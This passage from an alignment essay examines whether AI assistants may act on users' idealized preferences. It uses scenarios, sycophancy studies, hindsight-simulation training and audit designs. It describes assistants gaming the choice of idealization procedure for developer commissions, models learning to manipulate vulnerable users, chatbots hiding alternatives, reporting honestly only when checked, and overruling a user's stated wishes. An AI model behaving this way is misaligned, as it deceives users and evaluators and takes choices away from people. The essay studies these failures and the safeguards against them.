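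A fixed procedure may still contain loose terms. If Ruth accepts two equally general principles, "the most general principle she accepts" leaves a choice to whoever applies the procedure. The procedure may also be a bad one. Because of this risk, Yudkowsky wants CEV to be able to rewrite itself, but allowing that brings back some latitude.

Drawing a procedure at random removes the AI's choice without requiring anyone to decide which procedure is best. In Ruth's case, the expected commission falls from 10 to 13/3, or about 4.3. However, the assistant may be able to influence the list. If it gets seven slight variations of the last procedure added to the list, eight of the ten entries will yield a commission of 10, and the expected commission rises to 8.3. The evaluators could group similar procedures and draw a group first, but then they have to defend the grouping. Ruth may also have a more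 basic complaint that her assistant gave her money to strangers because of a lottery and called the result her considered opinion.

Another option is to let the AI act only where the procedures agree. Arbital's version of CEV does this across people, which is why it does not decide pizza toppings. If the rule were applied across procedures, the assistant would have to ask Ruth before dividing her money. This is probably the safest of these remedies when waiting does little harm. Its weakness is that some default has to apply while the procedures disagree. If the default is to continue a standing payment to the clinics, the developer gets the full 10 whenever there is disagreement, and the assistant can produce disagreement with just one eccentric but admissible procedure.

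Yudkowsky had a different objection to demanding agreement. In the essay that sets out his rules for weighing agreement, he also moves them out of the core of the design and treats them as arrangements that humanity might choose later. He feared that if they stayed in the core, people would find it too hard to agree on replacing the programmers' first attempt, so an early mistake could persist because not everyone wanted the same correction.

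### Saying more about what a value is

These remedies restrict who chooses among the admissible procedures but leave the procedures themselves unchanged. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) instead want a richer description of what people value, which might leave fewer procedures to choose from. They argue that a ranking of preferences contains no information about why someone holds them, so it can't distinguish a value from an addiction, a passing fashion or social pressure. Economists and philosophers have tried to fix this by counting only informed preferences, or by excluding choices made under conditions such as addiction. But the ranking doesn't determine what counts as "full information" or which conditions to exclude, so according to Edelman and colleagues, people who use these fixes rely on judgements about human flourishing that the ranking doesn't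 contain.

One proposal is to use "thick" models of value, which openly build in some of the judgements needed to choose among idealizations. A thick model might restrict what a value can be about, for example by excluding money because people want it as a means to other things. It might require a value to be connected with situations in which people actually rely on it, or to prove useful from many points of view. It might also require any change of values to be an improvement that the person could recognize, such as correcting an omission. If honesty conflicts with tact, for instance, respect for the other person may explain when each matters.

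This last requirement applies to Ruth's case. The procedure that sends everything to the clinics discards her loyalty to her brother because it conflicts with a principle. Under a thick model, that would count as an improvement only if her new outlook explained what had seemed important about the loyalty and why it should give way. It might, but the assistant would have to produce that explanation, not just show that her judgements are now consistent.

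Moral Graph Elicitation, an existing method, shows what kind of information such a model might use. A language model interviews people about a difficult choice, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It tries to get past slogans like "pro-life" and "pro-choice" and find out what each person would pay attention to when choosing, such as whether a reply is kind or supportive. Ruth might say that when she thinks about her brother, she pays attention to whether he still feels able to ask her for help. An evaluator could learn more from that answer than from a number between 0 and 100.

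The approach shifts some of the latitude to other decisions. Edelman and colleagues group the available theories under four headings, and a developer could choose among those theories much as the assistant chose among procedures. Someone also has to decide what counts as an omission in Ruth's values. Edelman and colleagues point out that a person could be asked to make infinitely many comparisons, so whoever selects the questions already relies on some theory of what values are. If the interviewer is the assistant under review, it can select questions that make Ruth's loyalty look like a habit. Edelman and colleagues also describe thick models as mostly theoretical so far, with few implementations. The main advantage of thick models for an audit is that the contested assumptions are written down, so someone other than the assistant can object to them before it acts.

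## Observable stand-ins for reflective judgement

Even if evaluators fix one idealization procedure for Ruth and don't let her assistant choose it, they can't observe what she would conclude under it. They need a stand-in, a judgement that people can give and that evaluators can use in place of the idealized one. The easiest stand-in to collect is the thumbs-up a user gives straight after a conversation, but it is a poor one, and there is now a good deal of evidence about how it fails.

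### What users approve of at the time

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude from one week of December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could lead users to form false beliefs, leave their moral judgements to Claude, or act against their own values. The most common severe form, a risk of false beliefs, appeared in only 0.076 per cent of conversations. But about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential of some kind.

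Sharma and colleagues then classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe potential for harm received a larger share of thumbs-up than average. When the text showed that the harm had happened, users who had adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, but users who had acted against their values gave ratings well below average. In one group of about 50 conversations, people had sent partners, relatives and exes messages that Claude had drafted or coached them on, and many regretted it at once, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". In another group of about 50, people had come to believe elaborate conspiracy theories, and some had ended relationships or lost money as a result, but most still believed the theories.

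The ratings show that people who noticed a problem complained and people who didn't notice were pleased. This is about the worst possible pattern for a test that is supposed to catch self-ratification, because the most successful influence gets the highest ratings, as it would have if Bob had rated the conspiracy feed. The data don't quite show that people approve of influence and regret it later, since each conversation has only one rating and nobody can follow a user from approval to regret. The low ratings for regretted actions are also partly an artifact of the classifier, which often identified such actions by the user's regret.

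Unlike ratings from ordinary use, experiments can compare users' reactions to different assistants. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI that either affirmed what they had done or did not. A sycophantic AI flatters its users or agrees with them too readily. People who talked with the sycophantic version rated themselves 25 per cent more in the right and were 10 per cent less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its responses 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

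Waiting may not be enough to change such ratings. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, ran a three-week experiment with 1,364 people, most of whom talked with an assigned AI every other day about personal matters. Users of the sycophantic version kept finding the conversations more helpful than users of a neutral version did, and felt better understood as the weeks went on. They also ended up slightly less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale). This doesn't show that anyone regretted using the AI. But a user who is a little less happy with her friends has no obvious reason to blame the chatbot, so her later rating of it may not reflect that loss.

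*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports evidence on the other side. Its 1,500 participants were given tasks such as investing money, forecasting stock prices and sharing money with a stranger. They said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with an AI. The AI offered 63 per cent more arguments for their leaning than against it. Even so, among people who had leaned in opposite directions, those who chatted with the AI ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who did not. A more flattering version had less of this effect, and users found it less useful and less enjoyable. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect some flattery and discount it.

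These results are compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues, who compared a sycophantic AI with a more candid one, not with no AI. A flattering adviser can be better than none and still worse than a frank one. Approval can also be a bad guide even if it doesn't reward more flattery. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) found no significant difference between users' ratings of an ordinary assistant and of two more flattering versions, but users rated a version instructed to put accuracy first as less respectful and less satisfying. When a simulated user kept challenging the assistants' answers, that version was right 81.9 per cent of the time, compared with 59.6 per cent for the ordinary one.

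### What happens when developers train on approval

In 2024 the main evidence about training came from simulations. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive them. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the models learned to pick them out and behaved well with everyone else. A company that checked average satisfaction, or tried the product on a few of its staff, would probably have missed the manipulation.

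Later research has studied real users, as described above, and the preference models that developers use in training. A preference model predicts which of several replies people would prefer and supplies the reward during training. Sharma and colleagues tested one by writing 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies, generating 32 replies to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and letting the preference model choose among them. The share of disempowering replies changed little when the model had more replies to choose from. This is more reassuring than the raw thumbs ratings, perhaps because the developers had trained this preference model to favour honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness. But the model also did little to reduce disempowering replies, and picking the best of 32 replies applies much less pressure than the full training Williams and Carroll used.

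Commercial incentives have the same effect. *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) points out that companies always have usage and retention figures available but rarely measure how users fare in the longer term.

### Judging advice by its simulated consequences

In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) try to improve the feedback itself. They argue that someone who rates advice on the spot is predicting how it will turn out, and that the advice influences this prediction. An AI can therefore raise its rating by making people too optimistic.

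Let *z* be the person's state of mind after the conversation, *s* the true situation, and *U*(*s*, *z*) how well things will go for a person in that state of mind in that situation. An immediate rating depends on

Σ *b*(*s* | *z*) × *U*(*s*, *z*), summed over *s*,

where *b* gives the person's own beliefs about the situation. Liang and colleagues replace those beliefs with the beliefs *w* of a world model, a system that predicts outcomes and never sees the conversation:

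Σ *w*(*s*) × *U*(*s*, *z*), summed over *s*.

The AI's words still affect what the person does, as advice should, but they no longer affect the estimate of what she will find when she opens the box.

In the main example, a customer needs a television with a particular feature, such as 8K resolution. The shop offers three, and only its chatbot can see the specifications. The customer asks questions and then buys one or leaves. The world model then shows whether the purchase has the feature. An evaluator who has seen the outcomes compares two such visits and says which service was better, and training pushes the chatbot towards the preferred behaviour. Ordinary training is the same except that the evaluator decides before seeing the outcomes. In both cases, a larger language model played the customer and the evaluator.

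Liang and colleagues scored each purchase for its true value to the customer. A television without the required feature scores −1, no purchase scores 0, and a suitable television scores up to 1, with less if a cheaper one would have been suitable too. In one set of runs, immediate feedback produced a chatbot with an average rating of 0.97 (on a scale from −1 to 1) and a true value of −0.71. With simulated hindsight, the rating fell to 0.41, but the true value rose to 0.18.

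Two hundred real people then tested two trained chatbots, half using each. Participants rated their chatbot, learned whether any item they had bought met the requirement, rated the chatbot again, and decided whether to return the item.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
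| True value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, measured by returns | 0.64 | 0.23 |

This is much more direct evidence of regretted approval than the Claude data, because the same people gave both ratings. The two chatbots would have looked equally good from the first row alone. But this is also an easy case, because the task took five minutes, the researchers assigned each participant a requirement, and a single fact determined whether the purchase met it. The customers were in Fred's position with the two boxes, and nobody tried to change what they wanted.

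### What hindsight leaves open

RLHS defines true value with the person's preferences held fixed. That is reasonable for televisions, but the method therefore protects people's predictions and not their preferences. Bob would look back on the conspiracy feed as a believer, so giving him hindsight amounts to scoring the feed by his final preferences. A more accurate simulation wouldn't help, since it would correctly show a contented believer.

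Evaluators could instead show the simulated future to Bob as he was before he saw the feed, or to someone like him who has never seen it. I-was-wrong moments would still count, because this judge could learn that the converted Bob had lost his friends or his savings. But the judge would have to rely on a description of what it is like to be converted, and whoever writes the description would have some control over the verdict.

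The AI can also influence which facts the customer never learns. Liang and colleagues report a failure in which a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers had them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot trained on hindsight said that only the $950 one did. The customer bought it, and hindsight would have confirmed that the racks were adjustable. By the scoring rule above, the purchase scored 770/950, or about 0.81, instead of 1.

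*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) defines regret as the shortfall between what someone chose and the best alternative, whether or not anyone feels bad about it. The dishwasher customer has $180 of regret in this sense but none in the ordinary sense. An AI that developers train to avoid complaints and returns can therefore do well by hiding alternatives. Liang and colleagues also tested a version that reveals everything, which is possible in a shop with three dishwashers, but nobody could give Ruth a complete list of what else she might have done with her money.

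Some consequences arrive after the hindsight ends. Liang and colleagues prove that a judgement made after *N* steps approaches a judgement of the whole future as *N* grows. When it compares two policies, its error is at most

*γ*^(*N*+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − *γ*),

where each step counts *γ* times as much as the one before. If each month counts for 10 per cent less than the last, a judgement after 12 months could still miss about a quarter of the largest possible difference between the policies, because 0.9^13 is about 0.25. An assistant that slowly wears down someone's friendships could do much of its damage in that gap.

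Liang and colleagues argue that even the AI's own world model is safe to use as the simulator, because its predictions don't depend on what the AI tells the customer, so the AI gains nothing by distorting them. When they used the small assistant's own model, the true value was 0.12, not far below the 0.18 with the larger model. The argument is sound for a chatbot that only learns which replies earn good marks. It would fail for an AI that knew its simulations helped to determine its marks and could adjust those simulations, because the AI would still have a reason to distort the predictions even if the simulator's prompt left out the conversation.

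The simulated evaluator also needs checking. Liang and colleagues compared it with 30 people in each of ten scenarios, and it matched the majority every time. That is encouraging, but an evaluator that matched the majority only 74 per cent of the time would still match it in all ten scenarios about once in twenty attempts. Matching a majority also doesn't show that an evaluator can predict one person's judgement, so Ruth's evaluators need information about her in particular. In *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), a model that tried to predict the preferences of individual buyers was right 61.6 per cent of the time, which the researchers judged too low to replace human evaluation.

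### Asking the real person later

An alternative to simulating the consequences of an AI's output is to wait until they happen. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) pairs a question asked when someone uses the output with another asked after the consequences are visible, and helps the person connect the two. Users not only corrected their first ratings but also reinterpreted what had happened and sometimes reconstructed their preferences.

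Delayed feedback can capture a legitimate change of mind that a first-day rating would miss, but it can also capture a change that the AI assistant caused. A randomized comparison, like the experiment in which some people deactivated Facebook, could show how much the assistant had changed its users, but not whether the change was for the better.

Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that the result of their endorsement test depends on when the evaluation takes place, so someone also has to choose the date. Suppose Ruth feels proud of her donations after a week, guilty about her brother after six months, and at peace with the decision after five years. A developer could then determine the verdict by choosing the date, just as they could by choosing the idealization procedure.

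An easier method is to ask people to think ahead. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), expert raters ranked advice while imagining that the recipient followed it for the next few months. This directs attention to consequences, and the raters may have been harder to flatter because they were not the ones seeking help. But they were still predicting those consequences, so advice that makes success sound likely can get a higher ranking, in the same way that the television chatbot raised its ratings.

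Evaluators can also give people better information about the AI itself. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes users who lost motivation and began to doubt their work after discovering that their confidence rested on ChatGPT's flattery. Learning how the AI had behaved changed their opinion of its help. Some of the work may still have been good, so their informed verdict could be too harsh. The verdict also depends on who informs them, because an assistant that describes its own conduct can influence an informed verdict almost as easily as an uninformed one.

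### Helping people work out what they think

*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, mentioned earlier as an example of AI-led reflection, replaces the single rating with a conversation. In its first study, 21 people each taught a system based on GPT-3.5 what they meant by "respectful" behaviour. They watched a character collect apples on a small grid shared with three others, each with its own orchard.

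The system first sorted recordings of the character into groups and showed the participant a typical one from each. The participant said whether the behaviour was respectful and why. A language model then guessed which features the participant was relying on, such as whether the character stayed in its own orchard, and suggested others to consider. The participant replied and could revise the earlier answers. Next, the system asked about the recording whose verdict it was least sure of. The whole conversation then became the instructions for a language model that judged new recordings on the participant's behalf.

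Afterwards, participants labelled 50 recordings. The system predicted their labels with 68 per cent accuracy, compared with 59 per cent for a version that collected judgements and explanations but held no reflective conversation. In a second study, nine people judged dilemmas about a self-driving car, and the figures were 65 and 53 per cent. An ordinary neural network trained on 30 of each person's own labels reached 79 per cent in the second study but only 59 per cent in the first. The conversation seems most useful when people mean different things by a word and there are few examples to learn from.

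The AI can still influence the questions and the suggestions. In interviews, several participants said that the system's suggestions had led them to reconsider what respect meant. They gave their labels after the conversation, so the accuracy figures don't show whether the system learned a participant's definition or taught the participant its own. Suppose someone would have agreed with the system about 12 of 20 recordings before the conversation, and the conversation persuades her to agree about two more. Accuracy rises from 60 to 70 per cent, although the system has learned nothing about her.

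Nobody knows how much of the improvement came about this way, and some changes of definition were probably for the better. Researchers could find out by having other participants label the recordings before any conversation, or reflect on questions that a person wrote.

### The AI as sole witness

Better stand-ins make some kinds of influence harder, and the RLHS results suggest that the gain can be large. None of them is uninfluenceable in the sense defined earlier, because the AI can affect something that goes into each verdict. They could still stand in for an uninfluenceable standard, such as what Ruth would have concluded under a procedure the evaluators fixed before she met the assistant, but the evaluators would then need someone to tell them what that standard implies.

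The assistant may be the best predictor of Ruth's considered views, better than her friends or Ruth herself, because it has read years of her messages. Using the best available predictor is reasonable. But if the assistant reports that Ruth would have approved of the payments to the clinics, and the evaluators accept this because nobody predicts Ruth better, they are letting the assistant judge its own conduct. The assistant can't change what Ruth would have approved of on reflection, but it supplies the only evidence the evaluators have about it.

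A good record doesn't solve this, because accuracy on earlier questions shows that the assistant can predict Ruth, not that it will report its prediction honestly when it has something to gain. An AI that predicts people very well can probably also predict which of its errors they would notice.

Evaluators can test an assistant's reports of people's reflective judgements against held-out human reflection, which the assistant has neither seen nor influenced. The assistant first records its predictions for a large number of people, and the evaluators then draw some of those people at random. Each spends a month thinking without access to the assistant or its prediction, using materials and records of the assistant's conduct that it didn't supply. Because the draw comes after the predictions, the assistant can't be honest only in the cases that will be checked. If it makes 100 false reports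 and the evaluators check 2 per cent of all cases, the chance that they check at least one false report is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87 per cent.

One wrong prediction proves little, since honest predictors also make mistakes, but the direction of the mistakes is more informative. The evaluators could have the assistant's developer earn its commission from the clinics in half of the cases and from payments to relatives in the other half, and tell the assistant which applies. An honest assistant's errors shouldn't favour whichever option earns the developer a commission. With yes-or-no verdicts, the evaluators would need about 400 people in each half to reliably detect a difference of ten percentage points. At a month of reflection per person, that comes to about 800 months, which is expensive but not unreasonable for a product with millions of users.

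A second predictor could help if a different organization built it and it was given no information about what the assistant had done or stood to gain. How much it helps depends almost entirely on whether the two make the same mistakes. Suppose the assistant predicts about 90 per cent of yes-or-no verdicts correctly and the second predictor about 80 per cent.

| | How often they agree | How often they are right when they agree |
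|---|---|---|
| Their mistakes are independent | 74 per cent | 97 per cent |
| The second predictor makes all of the assistant's mistakes and some of its own | 90 per cent | 89 per cent |

In the second row, the predictors agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence than the assistant's word alone. Two models with similar training data could easily be in that position, and evaluators can find out only by checking them against cases on which real people have reflected. So the evaluators should ask people to reflect on the cases where the predictors disagree, along with a random sample of those where they agree.

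These checks work for a month of reflection, perhaps for a year, but not for a century. Evaluators could compare the assistant's accuracy in predicting the results of a day, a week and a month of reflection, and trust its longer predictions less if accuracy falls quickly. That would give them some idea of its honest errors, but it would not rule out an assistant that reports truthfully only when people can check, and gives convenient answers about longer periods.

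The choice of people also matters. If the evaluators of the conspiracy feed sample its regular viewers, the recommender may correctly predict that most of them would still be believers after a month of thought. The evaluators would then judge its predictions honest, even though the feed had converted those viewers. To avoid this, the evaluators would have to recruit a comparison group before the feed launches and keep that group away from it.

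## Letting present objections limit what idealized preferences can license

Suppose these checks show that Ruth's assistant predicts people's considered views very well. It predicts that after a month of careful thought she would want all the money to go to the clinics. Ruth hears the reasons and says she still wants to help her brother. An assistant that serves only her idealized preferences should send the money to the clinics anyway, and tell her that she would agree if she understood.

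Nobody has manipulated Ruth here, and the prediction may well be right. But the assistant is overruling her with a claim about her idealized preferences, and a false claim would sound the same to her.

### A helper who knows better

Yudkowsky discussed this danger when he proposed CEV. He wrote that in everyday life, people should not extrapolate a friend's wishes past the point where the friend would readily agree, because they are bad at it and too inclined to interfere in other people's lives "for their own good". If Fred says "I've heard the argument and I still disagree", that settles the matter, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. Yudkowsky allows a few exceptions, such as parents and children.

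Yudkowsky thinks people can usually claim to act on someone's behalf only when the verdict is at short distance on his measure. The verdict on Ruth's money is further away, since she has heard the reasons and rejected them. It may be at medium distance, where she would need a long education before it seemed obvious in retrospect.

But Yudkowsky does not hold an AI to the same limit. He imagines giving Fred, the hunter-gatherer, a genie that warns him his wish is dangerous, then grants it when he angrily orders it to stop arguing. If the wish kills Fred, Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between giving him the genie and shooting him. He concludes that genies and humans need different precautions.

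This is persuasive about a lethal wish, but Ruth's wish to help her brother is not lethal. Yudkowsky argues for human restraint because people predict poorly and like to meddle. An AI might in principle have neither fault, but Ruth's evaluators can't assume that about her assistant. They have tested its predictions only for a month of reflection, and its developer earns a commission when it overrules her.

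An AI can also shorten the distance by being persuasive in conversation. If the assistant explains the verdict to Ruth, her readiness to agree partly reflects how persuasive the assistant is. Somebody else should explain the verdict to her before anyone calls it short-distance.

The philosopher Peter Railton built a related limit into his theory of what is good for a person. In "Facts and Values" (1986), he held that a person's good must be something she would find at least somewhat compelling or attractive, at least if she were rational and aware. A conception of her good that failed to engage her would be "intolerably alienated". This requirement excludes a good that no improved version of Ruth could care about. The clinics meet it because they would engage the idealized Ruth, though the actual Ruth may still find the verdict alien.

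Connie Rosati narrowed this gap in 1996 by requiring that the person also care, when she is calm and thinking normally, about what she would want under the idealized conditions. Ruth could then reject an idealization procedure that meant nothing to her, but she could also accept the procedure and still dislike its result. Both philosophers were explaining what is good for a person. Even if the clinics are the better choice for Ruth, that doesn't entitle her assistant to make the choice for her.

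### Forbidding and commanding

Yudkowsky's own safeguard makes it easier for idealized selves to forbid than to command. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that people's distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could understand. He thinks this may not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably does justify stopping them from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. As an idealized self becomes more distant from the present person, its commands should lose force much faster than its prohibitions. On this rule, Ruth's distant idealized self might stop the assistant from emptying her savings, but would struggle to make it send money to the clinics.

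One could object that any command can be reworded as a prohibition, since "send everything to the clinics" means the same as "let none of it go anywhere else". Yudkowsky's answer is to consider how much of the future a verdict rules out. If Ruth could divide her money in a hundred ways, forbidding one of them leaves ninety-nine, but forbidding ninety-nine leaves only one and so needs the much stronger support that he requires for a command.

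The safeguard still leaves plenty of room for paternalism, because much of what people resent in meddlers is prohibition. In the cheesecake example, the AI restrains other people as well as itself. If an assistant refuses to transfer Ruth's savings, she can still go to the bank, but she can't if it locks her out of the account. A cautious designer could therefore let idealized preferences forbid only the AI's own conduct. This works less well the more people depend on AI. If the assistant handles all of Ruth's payments and the bank has closed its branches, refusing a transfer restricts her almost as much as locking her out.

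### Requiring two approvals

A designer could go further and let an AI act only if both the idealized person and the present person approve. For Bob, the idealized approval would come from the original Bob, under a procedure settled before the feed reached him, and the present approval would come from Bob as he is when the AI would act. The table gives an example of each combination, before and after the feed converts him.

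| Who approves | Before the feed influences Bob | After he becomes a believer | May the system act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Local news he has asked for | Local news he still enjoys | Yes |
| Only the idealized Bob | A course on judging evidence, which bores him | A documentary answering the theories, which he now calls propaganda | No |
| Only the present Bob | Videos about a miracle diet he is curious about | More conspiracy theories | No |
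| Neither | Conspiracy theories | Selling his viewing history to a political campaign | No |

Bob's opinion of the conspiracy theories changes when he is converted, but the system still isn't allowed to show them to him because the idealized Bob objects. The system could have shown them as soon as he was converted if it needed only his present approval, and it could have made him sit through the documentary if it needed only his idealized approval.

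If Bob, who believes in conspiracy theories, asks for more videos about them, refusing is mildly paternalistic. The refusal is like a genie declining to grant a dangerous wish, and Bob can look for the videos elsewhere.

Under this rule, influencing Bob can't make something permissible if his idealized self would refuse it, but it can remove a permission by making him object. Bob might have been happy to watch the documentary before he became a believer, but he won't be now. If a regulator required the feed to offer corrections to users who approved of them, the company could avoid the expense by making its users hostile to corrections.

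Requiring two approvals also catches more mistakes than requiring one, as long as the mistakes are independent. Suppose the evaluators, using their estimate of the idealized Bob, wrongly approve 10 per cent of harmful proposals, and Bob himself wrongly approves 20 per cent. With independent mistakes, 2 per cent of harmful proposals get both approvals. If the system can talk Bob into anything the evaluators have already approved, 10 per cent get through and his approval adds no protection.

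### Letting every possible self object

Carroll and colleagues propose a stricter rule that doesn't single out any version of a person. Let *EU*(*π*, *θ*) be the total score that a person in state of mind *θ* would expect to give to the AI's policy *π*, and let *π*₀ be the policy of doing nothing. A policy is "unambiguously desirable" if

*EU*(*π*, *θ*) ≥ *EU*(*π*₀, *θ*) for every state of mind *θ* that the person could reach.

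So every self the person might become, however the AI behaves, has to consider the policy at least as good as inaction. Among the policies that pass, the AI must choose one to which no alternative is better for one self without being worse for another. Carroll and colleagues call this rule ParetoUD, after Pareto efficiency, the economists' term for the second condition, and the initials of "unambiguous desirability".

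In Bob's case only inaction passes. Over three steps, his two selves would give these totals:

| Steps with conspiracy theories | Original Bob | Influenced Bob |
|---|---|---|
| None | +30 | −300 |
| One | −80 | −100 |
| Two | −190 | +100 |
| Three | −300 | +300 |

More generally, if the system shows conspiracy theories on *k* of *H* steps, the original Bob's total is 10*H* − 110*k*. Doing nothing gives him 10*H*, so he objects unless *k* is zero. He also objects to showing the videos at random, because any chance of a video lowers his expected total. The influenced Bob prefers every other row to the first, but his preference doesn't override the original Bob's objection.

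The rule can allow influence that changes what someone wants. Suppose a pupil rates a maths lesson at 5 before learning to enjoy maths and at 20 afterwards, and rates having no lesson at 0 both times. The pupil prefers the lesson both before and after the change, so the rule allows the tutor to teach it.

But people object at first to many useful kinds of influence. Tired Diana has the same scores as the original Bob, so the rule forbids the trainer's nudge too. Letting each self lose a little wouldn't separate the two cases. One conspiracy theory video leaves the original Bob 110 points worse off than inaction would, and one nudge does the same to tired Diana, so any tolerance that allows the nudge also allows the video.

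The rule also favours whichever self does well when the AI does nothing. Inaction gives the influenced Bob −300, his worst possible total, but he cannot object to it, because the rule compares every other option with inaction. Now suppose Bob is a committed believer who would not recover by himself, and a system could offer him accurate information. He could block the offer, and the rule would leave him a believer, which is another form of lock-in.

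The rule also gives a veto to some rather strange selves. If an AI could use sustained cruelty to turn someone into a person who hates all help, that person counts as reachable and can object to every kind of help. A more persuasive AI can produce more selves, so the rule will usually allow it to do less. This may be sensible caution about a powerful system, but some of the objections restricting it would come from people nobody would want to create.

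A designer could add the idealized Bob to the list of selves, with the same veto as the others and no power to command. That fits Yudkowsky's preference for listening to "no". But adding him can only reduce what the AI may do, and in many of the cases Carroll and colleagues examine, the AI was already allowed to do little. They accept that the rule is conservative, and suggest that if no action passes, people should ask whether to build the system at all.

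### When the objection itself is manipulated

A veto protects Bob only while the system cannot remove it. In the example, he returns to his original self after one step without conspiracy theories, so the original Bob is always on the list of reachable selves. If the conversion were permanent and the evaluators drew up a new list afterwards, the believer would be the only self on it. He prefers conspiracy theories to inaction, so even the strictest of these rules would approve the feed. To prevent this, the evaluators have to draw up the list before the system starts and keep the original Bob on it even after he no longer exists.

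Ruth's objection is just as open to manipulation. Suppose her assistant can't send the money without her agreement, so it spends three weeks discussing the clinics with her until she agrees. Both approvals are now in place. The assistant may have acted as a considerate adviser would, since persuading someone is normally better than overruling them, or it may have steered her in the way described earlier.

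To protect herself, she could tell the assistant not to try to change her mind about her brother. But the assistant might first persuade her to withdraw that instruction, perhaps by calling it closed-minded. If she also told it not to argue about that instruction, it might persuade her to withdraw the second one in the same way. The regress ends only at an objection the AI cannot influence.

The evaluators could arrange this by recording Ruth's objections before she uses the assistant, and dropping them only if she withdraws them after some time without it. Unlike a permanent record, this lets her change her mind. But the wait might harm her brother or the patients, and nobody knows how long the break should be. In the experiments with chatbots that argued about moral dilemmas, much of the effect remained after two weeks. Alternatively, she could give the veto to a friend who doesn't use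 the assistant, but the friend would then be exercising some of the paternalism that the veto was supposed to prevent.

It also matters whether the AI needs Ruth's approval or only the absence of her objection. If silence is enough, the AI has more freedom to act whenever she fails to notice something. The ratings of Claude conversations suggest this could easily happen, since people who had adopted false beliefs mostly kept rating the conversations favourably. Requiring a clear "yes" removes that advantage, but a user who is asked for permission forty times a day will soon agree to everything. It seems better to ask rarely, about decisions that are large or hard to reverse.

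### Norms for a role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues against judging AI by how well it satisfies preferences. It points out that it is unclear what aligning an AI with a person's preferences means once those preferences change or conflict. The paper proposes judging an AI by normative standards suited to its social role. A narrow system would be judged by the standards of its task, and a general assistant by the ideal of a good assistant. All the relevant stakeholders should negotiate and agree on these standards.

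This approach can separate Bob from Diana, which no rule based on their scores could do. A personal trainer's job includes pushing a tired client who signed up for that, but a librarian's job doesn't include turning a reader into a conspiracy theorist so that he will borrow more books. If a recommender's role is like a librarian's, the feed has failed at it, whatever Bob thinks afterwards. Role norms can also limit paternalism. A good financial adviser warns a client who is about to make a mistake, then carries out the client's instruction, and doesn't need a theory of the client's ideal self to do either.

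The difficulty reappears when people set the norms. A recommender's stakeholders include its users, and if the feed has converted most of them, they may agree that a good recommender shows people what the newspapers hide. The feed would then still have changed the standard it is judged by, though more slowly and through the stakeholders' agreement.

The paper favours contractualist methods, which look for terms that people with different values could all accept. But an AI can influence what people actually accept. If the methods instead use what people would accept if they were reasonable and well informed, someone has to decide what counts as reasonable and well informed, and that person has the same kind of latitude that idealizing preferences allows.

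Moving the problem to this level still has advantages. A system seeking Bob's approval has to influence only him, but to change a professional norm it would have to influence many people, including some who never use the system. The negotiation can also be public, so critics can challenge it. Librarians, doctors and trainers settled many of their norms before AI existed, which gives negotiators a starting point that no AI has shaped.

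These advantages are smallest for roles without a history, such as an AI companion's. They also depend on who assigns the role. If a company can describe its feed as entertainment when it recommends conspiracy theories and as news when it applies for a subsidy, it can choose its norms just as Ruth's assistant chose its procedure. Whoever enforces the norms would also have to assign the role.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

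Two leading developers have published their views on when a model should defer to what a user says. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) introduced a document that describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its Claude models and that it uses to train them. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith write that acceptable forms of reliance on Claude are "those that a person would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, and Claude can simply provide it. The situation is different if the person has said that they want to improve.

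In Claude's constitution, reflective endorsement limits what Claude does and gives it little power to overrule anyone. Users have a right to make decisions about their own lives. If a user asks Claude to fix a bug in a way it disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should try to fix the bug as asked. It should not assume too much about what a user "really" wants, and should ask when a request is truly ambiguous. The constitution describes manipulation and flattery as corrosive, and paternalism and moralizing as disrespectful. This fits the view in Carlsmith's earlier essay that idealized selves are advisers with only the authority a person grants them.

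OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (OpenAI, 29 October 2026) announced a new version and explained that models need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their literal instructions. The spec's central passage on reflection, quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), criticizes models that optimize for immediate approval, but also warns that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency.

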